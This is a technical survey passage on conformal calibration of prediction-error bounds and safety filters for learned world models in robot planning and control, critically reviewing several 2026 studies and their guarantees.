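### Covering a whole rollout

A plan of 20 steps needs a bound that holds at all 20. The simplest method is a union bound, which adds the steps' failure probabilities. For 90% coverage overall, each step may fail 0.5% of the time. That takes at least 199 calibration transitions, and with exactly 199 the threshold is the largest ratio among them. The result still bounds only one-step errors, so the planner has to compute how they grow along the rollout. A multiplier fitted at one step isn't enough, as Singh found with the four-legged robot.

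Alternatively, engineers can calibrate on whole rollouts and give each one a single score, its largest error relative to what is typical at that step:

$$R_i=\max_{h}\frac{\lvert s_h^{(i)}-\hat s_h^{(i)}\rvert}{\sigma_h}.$$

The quantile of these scores bounds the error at every step at once, including accumulated error. Coverage of 90% requires at least nine rollouts. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) makes such bounds tighter by optimising the weight of each step. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) calibrates the gap between predicted and true trajectories, then tightens the constraints the planner must satisfy.

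*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) applies a whole-rollout score to parking from camera images. Small networks convert a world model's predicted latent states into the vehicle's position and heading, so the bounds are in physical units. When parking a tractor with a trailer, calibrated bounds and a backup manoeuvre reduced safety violations from 34% of trials to none, and successes rose from 60% to 82%. There were no violations in 288 trials across three tasks, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

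They caution that the guarantee doesn't hold for all the plans a planner examines at once. If the bound fails for 10% of plans, it will fail for about 100 of 1,000 candidates, and the planner is more likely to choose those whose predictions are too optimistic. The guarantee applies to the chosen plan only if that plan is exchangeable with the calibration rollouts and the vehicle completes it without replanning.

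### A calibrated tube in latent space

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, combine one-step calibration with robust planning in a world model's latent space. They use recorded transitions to compute an ellipsoid meant to contain the model's one-step error, dividing the allowed failure rate evenly among the steps of a plan. A second ellipsoid encloses 90% of the calibration states and serves as the in-domain region. A classifier marks the latent states that break a safety constraint, using a threshold calibrated on images of violations.

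The planner chooses its actions together with a feedback controller that corrects deviations. It computes a tube around the planned path containing all the latent states that the error ellipsoids allow, and this tube has to stay inside the in-domain region and clear of violations. Nath and colleagues prove that the real latent state stays in the tube for the whole plan with at least the chosen probability. The proof requires the errors at every step to be exchangeable with the calibration errors. Staying in the in-domain region makes exchangeability more plausible but can't rule out changed dynamics.

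They tested the planner on about 35 simulated trials per task. The table gives the share without a violation.

| Task | Full method | In-domain region, no tube | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm with forbidden joint angles | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moving a cube below a height limit | 94% | 31% | 25% |
| Moving a rope over an obstacle | 100% | 69% | 78% |

The tube made most of the difference, while the in-domain region alone had no consistent effect.

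These results are better evidence that the planner works than that its guarantee holds. The allowed failure rate was 10% for the arm and the cube but 40% for the rope. If that rate applies to whole plans, the rope's plans are guaranteed to succeed only 60% of the time. If it applies to single steps, the allowed failure rates add up to at least 100% over the ten-step plans for the cube and the rope, so a union bound guarantees nothing. The calibration transitions also came from the expert rollouts used to train the models. Networks usually fit their training data better than new data, so any overlap between the two sets would make the bound too narrow.

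### Adjusting the bound while acting

The safety filter in Cao and Bansal's *When World Models Lie* updates its bound from the errors it observes. At each step it measures the distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the new image. It then searches all latent states within a radius of the next prediction for the one with the lowest safety value, and switches to a fallback policy if that value is too low. The radius is the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of past errors, where

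$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the last error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With their settings, $\alpha=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.05$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which enlarges the radius, and each success raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in five is a miss.

In a simulation, a car entered a slippery zone that made it move 1.5 times as fast as in training. Ensemble disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside, and the disagreement-based filter of Seo and colleagues let the car crash. The observed error rose sharply, and the new filter steered the car away in time. On a simulated robot arm, by contrast, the disagreement-based filter often classed the arm's state as unfamiliar, which kept failures low but repeatedly stalled the robot.

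Cao and Bansal also did 480 runs replaying recorded throws of a real robot arm tossing a tomato into a bin. When they delayed the camera images by ten steps, their filter rescued twice as many of the failed throws as the best competing filter.

The method guarantees a long-run share of misses, whatever the data. Without an upper limit on the radius, the share over the first $T$ steps differs from 20% by at most $17/T$, so 100 steps can include up to 37 misses. Those misses may cluster as the car approaches an obstacle. A rule that repeatedly set an infinite radius for four steps and a zero radius for the fifth would also miss at most 20% of the time, without using any information about the model's error.

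Cao and Bansal limit the radius because a very large one would include latent states that no real scene could produce, but this weakens the guarantee. In the tomato experiment, the guarantee allows misses on up to 45% of steps in the long run, and that bound holds with a probability of only 75%. A step without a miss can still be unsafe, because the learned safety value may be wrong. They say that the filter reacts to errors and has no formal safety guarantee, and that its interventions can break exchangeability if the calibration data contain no recovery actions.

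### How many safe actions a calibrated filter refuses

Calibration can limit how often a filter accepts an unsafe action, but a filter that refused everything would also meet the limit. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured such excessive refusal in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. In their simulated maze, which contains a randomly placed block, a planner steers a ball towards a goal and the filter brakes the ball whenever it refuses an action. They calibrated three filters, each built on a different latent state, to accept 2% of hazardous actions.

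The comparison of latent states groups similar latent states and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse a hazard only by refusing everything in its cell. To accept no recorded hazard, it must therefore refuse at least this share of safe actions. The trained filters can distinguish cases within a cell and may accept a few hazards, so they refuse a smaller share of safe actions.

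| Latent state from | Overlap | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained on safety labels | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

All three filters meet the 2% target within sampling error, but the first accepts 15% of the hazards that the block causes. This is a measured example of the rough-patch problem. The world model's latent state no longer represented the block. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the first filter made the same decision in both scenes of every pair, although the same action was hazardous in one and safe in the other.

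Stricter targets made the filters refuse more safe actions. When the filters could accept at most 0.2% of hazards, the first refused 67% of safe actions and the third refused 28%. Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision, compared with 7% for the third filter. These results come from one environment and one world model. The calibration data contained random actions, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending the guarantee to a planner's actions for future work.

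### Calibrating on normal data alone

Mootz and colleagues could limit missed hazards because they had examples of hazards to calibrate on. A detector of unforeseen changes usually has only normal data for calibration. A threshold at the 95th percentile of normal errors limits false alarms to about 5% of new normal transitions, but it doesn't determine how many changes the detector will catch.

Prashant and colleagues nevertheless claim a guaranteed detection rate of $1-\delta$ in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*. Five autoencoders reconstruct the next state given the current one, and the alarm goes off if all five errors exceed a threshold, set so that a share $\delta$ of normal errors fall below it. With $\delta=5\%$, 95% of normal errors exceed the threshold, and if the five errors were independent, 77% of normal transitions would set off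 the alarm. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate, which they use the ensemble to reduce.

Even then, the guarantee holds only if errors after a change tend to be at least as large as normal ones, which normal data can't show. For example, if the block jammed against a wall and the agent didn't push it, its speed would stay at exactly zero, and a good model's error would be smaller than the usual noise.

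In tests on four simulated environments with altered physics or disturbed actions, the detector's AUROC was 0.73 to 0.81. PEDM, the detector that scores the closest of many predictions, had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.80. AUROC covers all thresholds, so these results don't test the claimed detection rate, which depends on the threshold chosen.
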